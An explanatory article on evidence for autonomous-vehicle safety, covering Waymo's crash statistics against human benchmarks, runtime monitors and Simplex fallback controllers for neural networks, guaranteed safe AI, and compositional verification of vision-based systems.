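Unlike most of its competitors, the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which it puts at 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Nearly 90% of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

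| Crashes with | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and treat the human rates as known, which makes them slightly too narrow. They also don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

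Kusano and colleagues used this method in a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The newer figures come from applying the same method to almost five times the distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund, has made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read 736 reports of crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had more crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's total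 was 68% lower.

The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The difference between the two San Francisco figures may come partly from the type of crash counted and partly from the benchmark, because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts usually have more crashes.

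The IIHS comparison isn't fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage, and coding the reports required subjective judgement. But IIHS chose the crashes itself, and the comparison still found a large reduction.

Zipper (2026) remains unconvinced in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Quartz mentions several common criticisms: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, severe crashes are few, and much of the evidence comes from the company or its partners. Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable but says nobody knows how many miles they drive. These are good reasons not to extend the result to other places or to stricter benchmarks, but they don't explain away the reduction of about 80% in injury crashes on the streets where the cars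 drive now.

### Why injuries come before deaths

Suppose a car really has 80% fewer crashes of some kind than human drivers. Over a distance in which human drivers would average ten such crashes, the car would average two and have a 95% chance of having at most four. Four is few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the car's crash rate is below the human one. The rarer such crashes are among human drivers, the longer this distance is.

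| Event | Human rate per million miles | Distance with ten expected events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 2.7 million miles |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 48 million miles |
| Death | 0.0109 | 917 million miles |

The first two rates are Waymo's benchmarks for its cities, and the third is RAND's national figure. Waymo passed 48 million miles around the end of 2024. At its recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, it would reach 917 million in the second half of 2029. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

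News and web reports describe at least three fatal crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*.
- In Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and drove off, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports.
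- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, adds that the Waymo was empty.

The Waymo does not appear to have started the crash in any of these cases. A fair comparison still has to include these deaths, because the human rate of 1.09 includes people who died in crashes that somebody else caused. Leaving them out would give zero deaths in 271 million miles, almost exactly RAND's 275 million.

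The San Francisco and Tempe crashes happened within the 271 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Two deaths are compatible with any true rate between 0.09 and 2.7 per 100 million miles, so the death rate for Waymo's cars could be one-twelfth of the national average or more than twice as high. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

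A system that reduces serious injuries will probably reduce deaths too, but not necessarily by the same proportion. For example, a car that avoided most moderate crashes but none of the worst ones would reduce injuries far more than deaths.

### What the record covers

Waymo's comparison applies to surface streets in five urban areas, none of which gets much snow. It leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little for a comparison. Statistically, the record is a sample from one operational profile.

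It also leaves out some crashes that a Waymo may have helped cause. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. Understanding AI describes a crash from October 2025 that this rule would exclude because nothing hit the Waymo. A routing error sent the car, which wasn't qualified for freeways, onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

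The same article reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that led to an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the mistakes that the Waymos may have made involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The cars seem more prone to braking for obstacles that aren't there than to failing to brake for real ones.

The record also depends on Waymo's remote employees. A car can request information from one of them when a situation is confusing. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an employee in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The crash statistics therefore measure the software and this support together. If Waymo assigned each employee many more cars, or if the connection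 failed more often, the miles already driven would be weaker evidence of safety.

### Carrying evidence across updates

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. Waymo defends this by pointing out that smaller groups of miles have less statistical power, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. The pooled data show whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but not whether the latest version is as safe as the average of its predecessors.

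At one extreme, engineers could restart the count after every update, and no version would ever collect enough miles. At the other, they could assume that every update is harmless. Zhao and colleagues propose something in between, in which the assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence with the 90% prior. To make the same claim, the new version needs the following distance, also without a fatality:

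| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Waymo's whole fleet drives 19 million miles in a little over a month and 170 million in ten months, by which time the company would probably have changed the software again. The 170 million miles is more than the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met its engineering goal but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If engineers can independently justify 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal, they are better off starting the assessment again. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

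Even a correction for a known fault may not justify a φ of 99%. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company said corrective software was on all its cars by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave. The fleet has also driven far more since that date than before it, so the count doesn't prove the correction failed. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

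Engineers can raise φ with evidence gathered before the release. Zhao and colleagues mention simulated driving and libraries of regression tests, which repeat situations that earlier versions handled correctly. Regression tests can catch a fault that has returned, but they are less likely to catch a new one, because a retrained network can change its behaviour in situations outside the library.

### The first release

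A developer can't use driverless miles to justify its decision to start driving without a human, because it hasn't driven any yet. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, then checks that decision against the crash record.

Companies gain some road experience before the first release from cars with a human supervisor on board. Supervisors take over far more often than cars crash, so a decline in the rate of these takeovers, called disengagements, soon becomes visible. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating this decline as evidence of safety. Supervisors sometimes take over unnecessarily, and they also miss dangers that happen to pass without harm. As the car improves, they may trust it more and pay less attention, which reduces disengagements even if the remaining faults are just as dangerous. A trend over past versions also doesn't show whether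 the newest update has made the car worse.

Another RAND study, which Waymo cites, found in a model that releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports early release only if the cars are already at least slightly safer, and before the first release nobody has driven enough miles to show that they are.

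A company can still limit the harm if it is wrong. Suppose a new car is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. In its first million miles, it would cause about 0.1 deaths on average and have about 38 injury crashes, so the company would notice the problem quickly and could withdraw the car. Over 271 million miles, the same car would cause about 30 deaths.

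## Can a runtime monitor and a fallback controller supply the missing guarantee?

Withdrawing a dangerous car after a few dozen crashes limits the harm, but it doesn't help the people in those crashes. A runtime monitor could act sooner, after the network produces a wrong output but before the car responds to it. Bensalem and colleagues, whose proposal depends on such a monitor, point out that it could make any network safe by rejecting every input, but the car would then be useless. A good monitor has to accept most inputs but reject nearly all of those the network gets wrong.

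### Boxes around past decisions

The monitor that Bensalem and colleagues describe compares each new decision with recorded ones. Engineers would build and use it as follows:

1. They run the finished network on labelled images. For each decision, they record the network's internal features, such as the outputs of one of its last layers, and whether the decision was correct.
2. They group similar records into clusters.
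3. They enclose each cluster in a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for every feature.
4. They mark a box as good if it represents correct decisions and as bad if it represents wrong ones. Boxes that remain uncertain play no part in the guarantee.
5. In operation, the monitor reads the same features for each new image. It accepts the decision only if they lie in a good box.

Suppose a good box for the answer "pedestrian" covers values from 0.2 to 0.9 for one feature and from 1.1 to 1.8 for another. The monitor accepts an image with the values 0.5 and 1.3. It gives a warning if the values are 0.5 and 2.4 and no other good box contains them. Real boxes have many more features, but the check still only compares numbers, so it takes very little time.

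Bensalem and colleagues want to establish two statements about this monitor. One limits the error within each box b:

P(err_b ≤ ε_b) ≥ 1 − δ_b

where err_b is the probability that the box's verdict is wrong for an image that falls into it. The other limits the probability, out, that an image falls into no confirmed box at all:

P(out ≤ ε_out) ≥ 1 − δ_out

They leave combining the two statements to future work. A simple version needs only the union bound, the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances.

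### What the guarantee would cost

Suppose the monitor has 200 good boxes, and engineers want to show that the error in each box is at most 0.1%, with δ_b = 0.0001. The chance that at least one of the 200 bounds is false is at most 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. So with 98% confidence, the network is wrong on at most 0.1% of the images that the monitor accepts.

By the rule for error-free tests, this takes about 9,200 images per box with no errors, or 1.8 million in all. The real number would be higher, because images don't spread evenly over the boxes. If a box receives only one image in 100,000, the engineers have to collect about 920 million images to get 9,200 for that box.

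They could instead test all accepted images together, which gives the same 0.1% bound with the same confidence from only about 3,900 images. But this bound holds only for the current mix of images. Separate bounds for each box, like separate tests for each kind of weather, still hold if the mix changes, as long as the error within each box stays the same. Fog could break this condition if foggy images fall into the same boxes as clear ones but the network makes more errors on them.

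The engineers must also finalize the boxes before drawing these samples. A good box encloses decisions already known to be correct, so testing on those decisions would show no errors, however unreliable the network was.

Even if all this succeeds, the car may be hard to use. If 2% of images fall outside the good boxes, a detector that processes ten images a second raises an alarm every five seconds on average. Consecutive images are similar, so the alarms would probably come in bursts. The 0.1% bound also still allows about 35 wrong outputs an hour without raising an alarm.

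### How many errors do monitors catch?

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a box monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It also combines the box monitor with two simpler monitors. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The other checks that the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges are within the range of the training images. The 2,212 test images showed 79 runways that the network had not seen in training.

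The first two columns of figures are percentages of all images. The last column follows from those two and the network's overall error rate of 20.2%.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
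| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught about half of the errors. This is only a little better than chance, since rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The error rate was 17.7% on the accepted images, compared with 20.2% on all images. This small improvement is a problem for the proposal of Bensalem and colleagues, because sampling can bound a network's error rate without a monitor. Adding one is worthwhile only if it makes the accepted outputs much more reliable. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

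They also corrupted the images. With strong random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them, yet the box monitor rejected only 6% of the wrong outputs, while rejecting 46% of the correct ones. This is possibly because the monitor examines the features of each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when the network reports none. Such a monitor would also have nothing to examine if a detector missed a pedestrian. The monitor for image properties rejected every image with strong noise, but it caught only about one in six errors under a medium "frosted" blur.

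The image-property monitor is a simple example of out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. But a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured how well such detectors recognise images in which a network misses at least one person. Their score is the probability that a detector rates a random image of this kind as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 50%. On ordinary photographs, three standard out-of-distribution detectors scored between 52% and 54%.

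Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on examples of missed people. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and warns if they disagree. It scored 93%. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the photographs. With the monitor's threshold set to reject about 5% of the safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

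The improvement was much smaller for kinds of images that were not in the monitor's training data. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six unfamiliar types of image, which also included cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The monitor had accepted these images, so about two thirds of the people in them were missed without a warning. The monitor is also a trained network, and nobody can write a complete specification for it either.

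Other experiments confirm that success depends on the kind of shift. *TASTE* (2026) reports large differences between data sets and between types of corruption. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found one cause by labelling artefacts in 11,355 images by colour and then swapping the colours. Detectors were usually better at recognising subtle artefacts that resembled the part of the image the network bases its decision on. If this holds on roads, a monitor for a pedestrian detector may be worst at noticing objects that look least like pedestrians.

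The best recent figures come from small tests. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures in 100 difficult scenarios and gave no false alarm in 100 normal ones. In one failure, glare made the detector miss a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 images in a row. With only 31 failures and 100 normal scenarios, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%, and the false alarm rate in normal scenarios could be as high as 3.6%.

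A correct alarm can also come too late. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor for large robot-control models. On three sets of tasks with one model, the median alarm came 17 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 148 steps for a rule that waits until an attempt takes unusually long. But at ten steps a second, a car at 70 km/h would still travel 33 metres in 17 steps. Engineers can get earlier warnings by setting a more sensitive threshold, but *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) shows that this also produces more false alarms.

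### A rule that doesn't depend on the network

All these monitors are meant to detect whether the network is right. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, instead lets a learned controller take any action, even a wrong one, as long as a simpler, verified fallback controller could still prevent an accident. A verified rule checks this condition continually and switches to the fallback before the condition fails.

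Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The fallback controller brakes at b = 7 m/s², so it stops the car within v²/(2b). The rule runs every T = 0.1 seconds and assumes the worst that the learned controller could do until the next check, which is to accelerate at the car's maximum of a = 3 m/s². The learned controller stays in charge only if

d − (vT + aT²/2) ≥ (v + aT)² / (2b)

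The left side is the distance that would remain at the next check, and the right side is the braking distance from the speed the car would have by then. At 70 km/h, the condition holds as long as the obstacle is at least 29.8 metres away. The braking distance alone is 27.0 metres, so allowing for the worst case over a tenth of a second adds less than 3 metres.

The proof starts from a check at which the car can stop in time. If the condition holds, the car will also be able to stop in time at the next check, whatever the network does in between. If the condition fails, the fallback controller brakes and the car stops in time. A car that can stop in time at the start therefore never hits the obstacle.

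This guarantee is deterministic, and its proof doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can use a network of any size and replace it without changing the proof. For more complicated machines, a barrier certificate can describe the states from which recovery is possible. Zheng and colleagues also mention rules that compute the reachable set while the machine is running, if the computer is fast enough.

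Shielding is a variant that corrects single actions instead of replacing the controller. If a learned controller proposes accelerating towards the obstacle, the shield can reject this and allow a gentler action. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), if the learned part's first proposal violates a constraint, the safety layer sends back the constraint and requests another proposal. If that also fails, the safety layer brakes. The car therefore carries out only the verified braking action or actions that have passed the check. The proof requires that the check never approves an unsafe action, and that there is always a safe action leading to a state with another safe action.

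### The monitor needs the true state

In the braking example, the rule receives the exact distance to the obstacle, but a real monitor has to measure it. He and Schumann, who added a Simplex-style monitor to their runway-steering system, point out that their monitor's signals come from the system itself and cannot contain the true values. If a monitor takes its distances from the network it is supposed to check, it will miss a pedestrian whenever the network does.

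*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) checks a car's learned obstacle detector with a separate sensor and a conventional program. The sensor, a lidar, measures distances with laser light, and the program groups the measured points into objects. If the program finds an obstacle in the car's path that the learned detector missed, the car brakes to a full stop. Engineers can specify what this program must do because it only has to determine that something is there, not that it is a pedestrian.

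The lidar program comes with a proof that it detects every obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where the constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is then certain to detect an object 50 centimetres high at up to 30 metres, just far enough for the car to stop from 70 km/h. It is certain to detect an object 40 centimetres high only at up to 20 metres, so the car would have to stay below 57 km/h to guarantee stopping for that one. The proof thus turns into a speed limit that depends on the smallest obstacle the car must avoid.

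The Perception Simplex guarantee assumes that the lidar and the brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It therefore covers somebody standing in the road, but not somebody who walks into the road. Bansal and colleagues call people and vehicles that cross the car's path an open problem.

### When there is no safe fallback

Even with perfect detection, no controller can stop a car travelling at 70 km/h for a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead. To pass the same test at that distance, the car would have to drive below 27 km/h, even if the pedestrian then stood still. Next to a row of parked cars, somebody could step out even closer. Engineers have to decide which pedestrian behaviour the guarantee covers, and the car must drive slowly enough for a safe fallback to exist under those assumptions. An aircraft has a different problem, because it can't stop in the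 air.

The fallback also has to work as the model predicts. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 3.5 m/s², the car in the example starts braking when the rule requires but still hits the obstacle at 47 km/h or more. The engineers could base the rule on 3.5 m/s², but at 70 km/h the fallback would then take over at 58 metres instead of 30, even on dry roads, where this is unnecessary.

This is a general limitation of Simplex. The learned controller can operate only where engineers have proved that the fallback can recover, and that region is usually smaller than the one where the fallback can actually recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this region for mobile robots by providing several fallback controllers and calculating the safe region for the current situation.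 Their system kept the robot safe from deliberately introduced faults and from the mistakes of a controller trained to imitate examples.

Switching between controllers can also cause problems. After the fallback has slowed the car a little, the rule may return control to the network, which accelerates again and triggers the next intervention. Jäger and colleagues mention similar rapid switching, or chattering, in filters that correct single actions. To avoid this, He and Schumann phase one controller out gradually and set rules against switching back and forth. Their monitor can also switch to a second neural network before using the conventional fallback. That may improve performance, but the choice of network relies on statistical tests rather than a proof like the one for braking.

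In a car, caution leads to unnecessary braking, known as ghost braking. Perception Simplex treats everything in the lidar's field of view as if it were in the car's lane, so it can stop the car for a harmless object at the roadside. This protects people in front of the car but puts those in the vehicle behind at risk. Bansal and colleagues try to reduce unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer use the learned lane detector. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, stops accelerating for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

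Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from relying on unverified machine learning. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for a lane detector that is "independent" of the obstacle detector, meaning that neither output depends on the other. They prove that this exception preserves the original guarantee, which covers only faults in obstacle detection. But glare could still make both detectors fail at once, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

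They also compare the risk in that case. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault alone leads to a failure of the whole system, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both detectors are wrong, the probability of failure is

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new design
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer

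Bansal and colleagues call the increase over Perception Simplex marginal, but its size depends on f₁, f₂ and f₃. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three probabilities are 20%, 56% and 92%. Whether less ghost braking justifies the increase depends on how often both detectors fail together, which the proof does not establish.

### Guarding a foundation model

Engineers also want to control robots and vehicles with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can interpret images, follow instructions and plan. Verifiers cannot handle models of this size, so Zheng and colleagues propose in their October 2026 agenda to leave the model unverified and verify the system around it.

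In this design, the foundation model helps to build a symbolic world model instead of acting directly on the machine. The world model is an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relations, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left". Conventional programs then reason about this description. Engineers can verify these programs, the format and meaning of the data that pass between components, and the monitor that enforces the safety rules. The design also uses a Simplex architecture, in which the learned part proposes actions but can carry them out only while the safety conditions hold.

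Zheng and colleagues want the interface to include, along with a label such as "pedestrian", the evidence for that classification, the time and place for which it is valid, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the model is reliable. If a component can't classify something confidently, it should report "unknown". Engineers would also check each conversion between components, for example to ensure that "probably a pedestrian" doesn't become a definite yes or no before it reaches the planner.

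Engineers still have to set some parts of the design by testing, such as the level of uncertainty at which the system should hand over to the fallback controller. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold from such tests is not a formal guarantee. A monitor also can't check every property that engineers might prove in advance, because some depend on facts it can't observe or on the future, such as whether a pedestrian is about to turn round.

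The hardest problem is ensuring that the description matches the world. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the verified programs will treat the road as empty even when they work correctly. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and call for interfaces that carry evidence about how each statement was obtained, but this is a research goal they have not tested. Their agenda makes the unverified part easier to isolate, but perception still needs either statistical evidence or an independent sensor like the lidar in Perception Simplex.

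### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar approach, called "guaranteed safe AI", for AI systems in general. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The braking rule is a small example. Its world model is the equations for the car's motion, its specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle, and its proof takes a few lines.

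Other supporters have made much larger claims. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that make only sequences proven safe for humans, and computer chips that run only programs with a proof of safety. They think only mathematical proof would still work against an AI far more intelligent than people, because even that AI could not do what is provably impossible.

Critics reply that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody can describe the relevant part of the world accurately enough. Engineers used formal methods to rule out design errors in a computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a transistor that might fail on the way. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in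 the life of a single, very simple cell. The prediction would also require detailed data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect.

Another objection is that a certificate may not apply to the system in use. Even if a proof about a synthesis machine is correct, an inspector has to establish that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no hidden defect or later modification. Users of an AI service on the internet have no way to check this. AI systems may make proofs much easier to find, but that helps mainly with the verifier, and most of these objections concern the world model and the specification.

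The objections are convincing against proofs that a machine can never cause harm, but weaker against the narrower specifications that supporters have also proposed. Engineers don't need a model of the human body to prove that a synthesis machine's software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, or that a chip's control program shuts the chip down after a set time. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on risk in place of certainty. But narrower specifications protect against less. For example, a synthesis machine that rejects every listed sequence could still make a dangerous one that nobody had thought to list.

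## How do guarantees about components combine into a claim about the system?

Most of the methods so far produce guarantees about parts of a car, such as an error bound for the detector or a proof about the braking controller. Judging whether a pedestrian is safe requires a claim about the whole car. Multiplying the error rates of the parts, the obvious way to get one, can give a result that is wrong by a factor of millions.

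### Five misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of images. One miss does no harm, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, but after five misses in a row the car can no longer stop. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses all of five given images is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, perhaps because the pedestrian is standing in front of a dark wall. The chance becomes

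0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066

This is 66 million times as high, although the detector still misses 1% of images. With a pedestrian always in view, a run of at least five misses would happen about once in 32 years in the first case and every two and a half minutes in the second. Testing on single images drawn at random cannot distinguish the two detectors. Without further assumptions, a miss rate of 1% implies only that the chance of five misses in a row is at most 0.01, and the second detector's 0.0066 is not far below that.

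A tracker also helps less when misses cluster. In the example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a crash takes fourteen misses in a row because the tracker keeps a record of the vehicle ahead for a while. Requiring fourteen misses instead of five divides the probability by 10¹⁸ if misses are independent, but only by 2.6 if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9.

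Real perception misses have causes that persist over time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a car approaching a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 miles per hour, the detector's confidence was high at first, but its output then became inconsistent from one image to the next, which led to an unsafe situation. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the vehicle ahead on a highway vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the car began braking 0.6 seconds late on average and crashed in 27.3% of runs. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object.

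### A braking requirement in temporal logic

To connect the detector's errors with the car's behaviour, engineers need a precise requirement for the whole car. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give this example in temporal logic:

G (pedestrian → F₍₀,₅₎ speed = 0)

G means "at all times", the arrow means "implies", and F₍₀,₅₎ means "at some moment within the next five seconds". The whole formula means that whenever the car observes a pedestrian in the road, it must stop within five seconds.

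The difficulty is what "observes" means. If "pedestrian" means that the detector reports somebody, a car whose detector never reports anybody satisfies the requirement. If it means that somebody is really in the road, the requirement is the right one, but the car has to rely on a detector that may be wrong. Bensalem and colleagues found that an earlier temporal logic for uncrewed aircraft treats the measured distance to an intruder as correct. They propose adding error bounds to the statements themselves, for example by writing "pedestrian" with the subscripts ε and δ. The result for a system requirement φ should then have the form P(err(φ) ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, but they give no procedure for calculating it from the bounds on the components.

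One way to make progress is to split the requirement in two:

G (person in road → F₍₀,₁₎ detector reports person)
G (detector reports person → F₍₀,₄₎ speed = 0)

If both hold, the car stops within five seconds of someone entering the road. One team can now work on the detector and another on the controller and brakes.

### Contracts between components

This division of work, which perception contracts also use, is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Let M₁ be the controller and the machine, M₂ the camera and the network, P the safety property, and A an assumption about the network's outputs. The rule is that

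if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ always satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

No probabilities are involved, so clustered errors don't matter as long as A holds. But engineers have to find a suitable A and show that a real network satisfies it.

Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applies the rule to an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. Pasareanu leaves the network out of the analysis, allows its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and computes the weakest assumption about them under which the plane stays safe.

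This assumption permits harmless errors. Suppose the plane is well to the right of the line and heading further right. The network could report nine combinations of position (left, centre, right) and heading (left, straight, right), and three of them are safe. One is the correct report. The other two, "centre, heading right" and "right, heading straight", are wrong but still make the controller turn left.

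Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because the network is too large and the images it might receive can't all be described. Pasareanu therefore uses a runtime monitor that stops the system when the network's outputs violate the assumption. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it depends on the model of the plane's motion to determine which sequences of outputs are safe. The monitor may also stop the plane often if the network is inaccurate.

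In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) already thought it was difficult to obtain assumptions that combine easily with an analysis of the network. They verified a whole control loop instead, but its controller received exact measurements rather than images. Engineers also can't use the rule to work out how likely an accident is if the network sometimes breaks its contract, as it did in the cruise-control tests of Miao and colleagues.

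### Replacing the network with a table

Probabilistic abstraction gives such a number. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and TaxiNet in the model with a table of error rates derived from 11,108 labelled images. The rates for the heading are as follows.

| True heading | Images | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
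| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A second table covers the distance from the centre line, divided into five ranges. Simple rules, such as "if the plane seems centred and heading left, turn right", describe the controller and the plane's motion. The tables and rules together form a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the probability that the plane ever breaks a limit. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, which took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

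The first two steps are easy to calculate by hand. The plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. There is a 39% chance that a wrong estimate makes it turn anyway, including a 27% chance that it turns right. After a right turn, the plane is to the right of the line and heading right. There is then a 3.7% chance that another wrong estimate makes it turn right again, past 35 degrees. The chance that the plane breaks the limit within two steps is therefore about 1%.

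Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a monitor that rejects images on which the network's internal values suggest an error. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and the accuracy of the heading estimate rose from 70% to 76%. In the two-step calculation, the probability of breaking the limit fell from 0.98% to 0.43%.

After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, the ten pictures are independent, so the probability of an abort is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But if glare spoils one picture, it will probably spoil the next one too, so the real system might abort far more often.

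The table has the same weakness as the pedestrian example, which treated misses as independent. It gives the probability of each estimate in a given state, and the model draws a new estimate from it at every step. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in some state and the state doesn't change, the model puts the probability of five misses in a row at 10⁻¹⁰, regardless of what caused the first. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the images must be independent samples from a fixed distribution.

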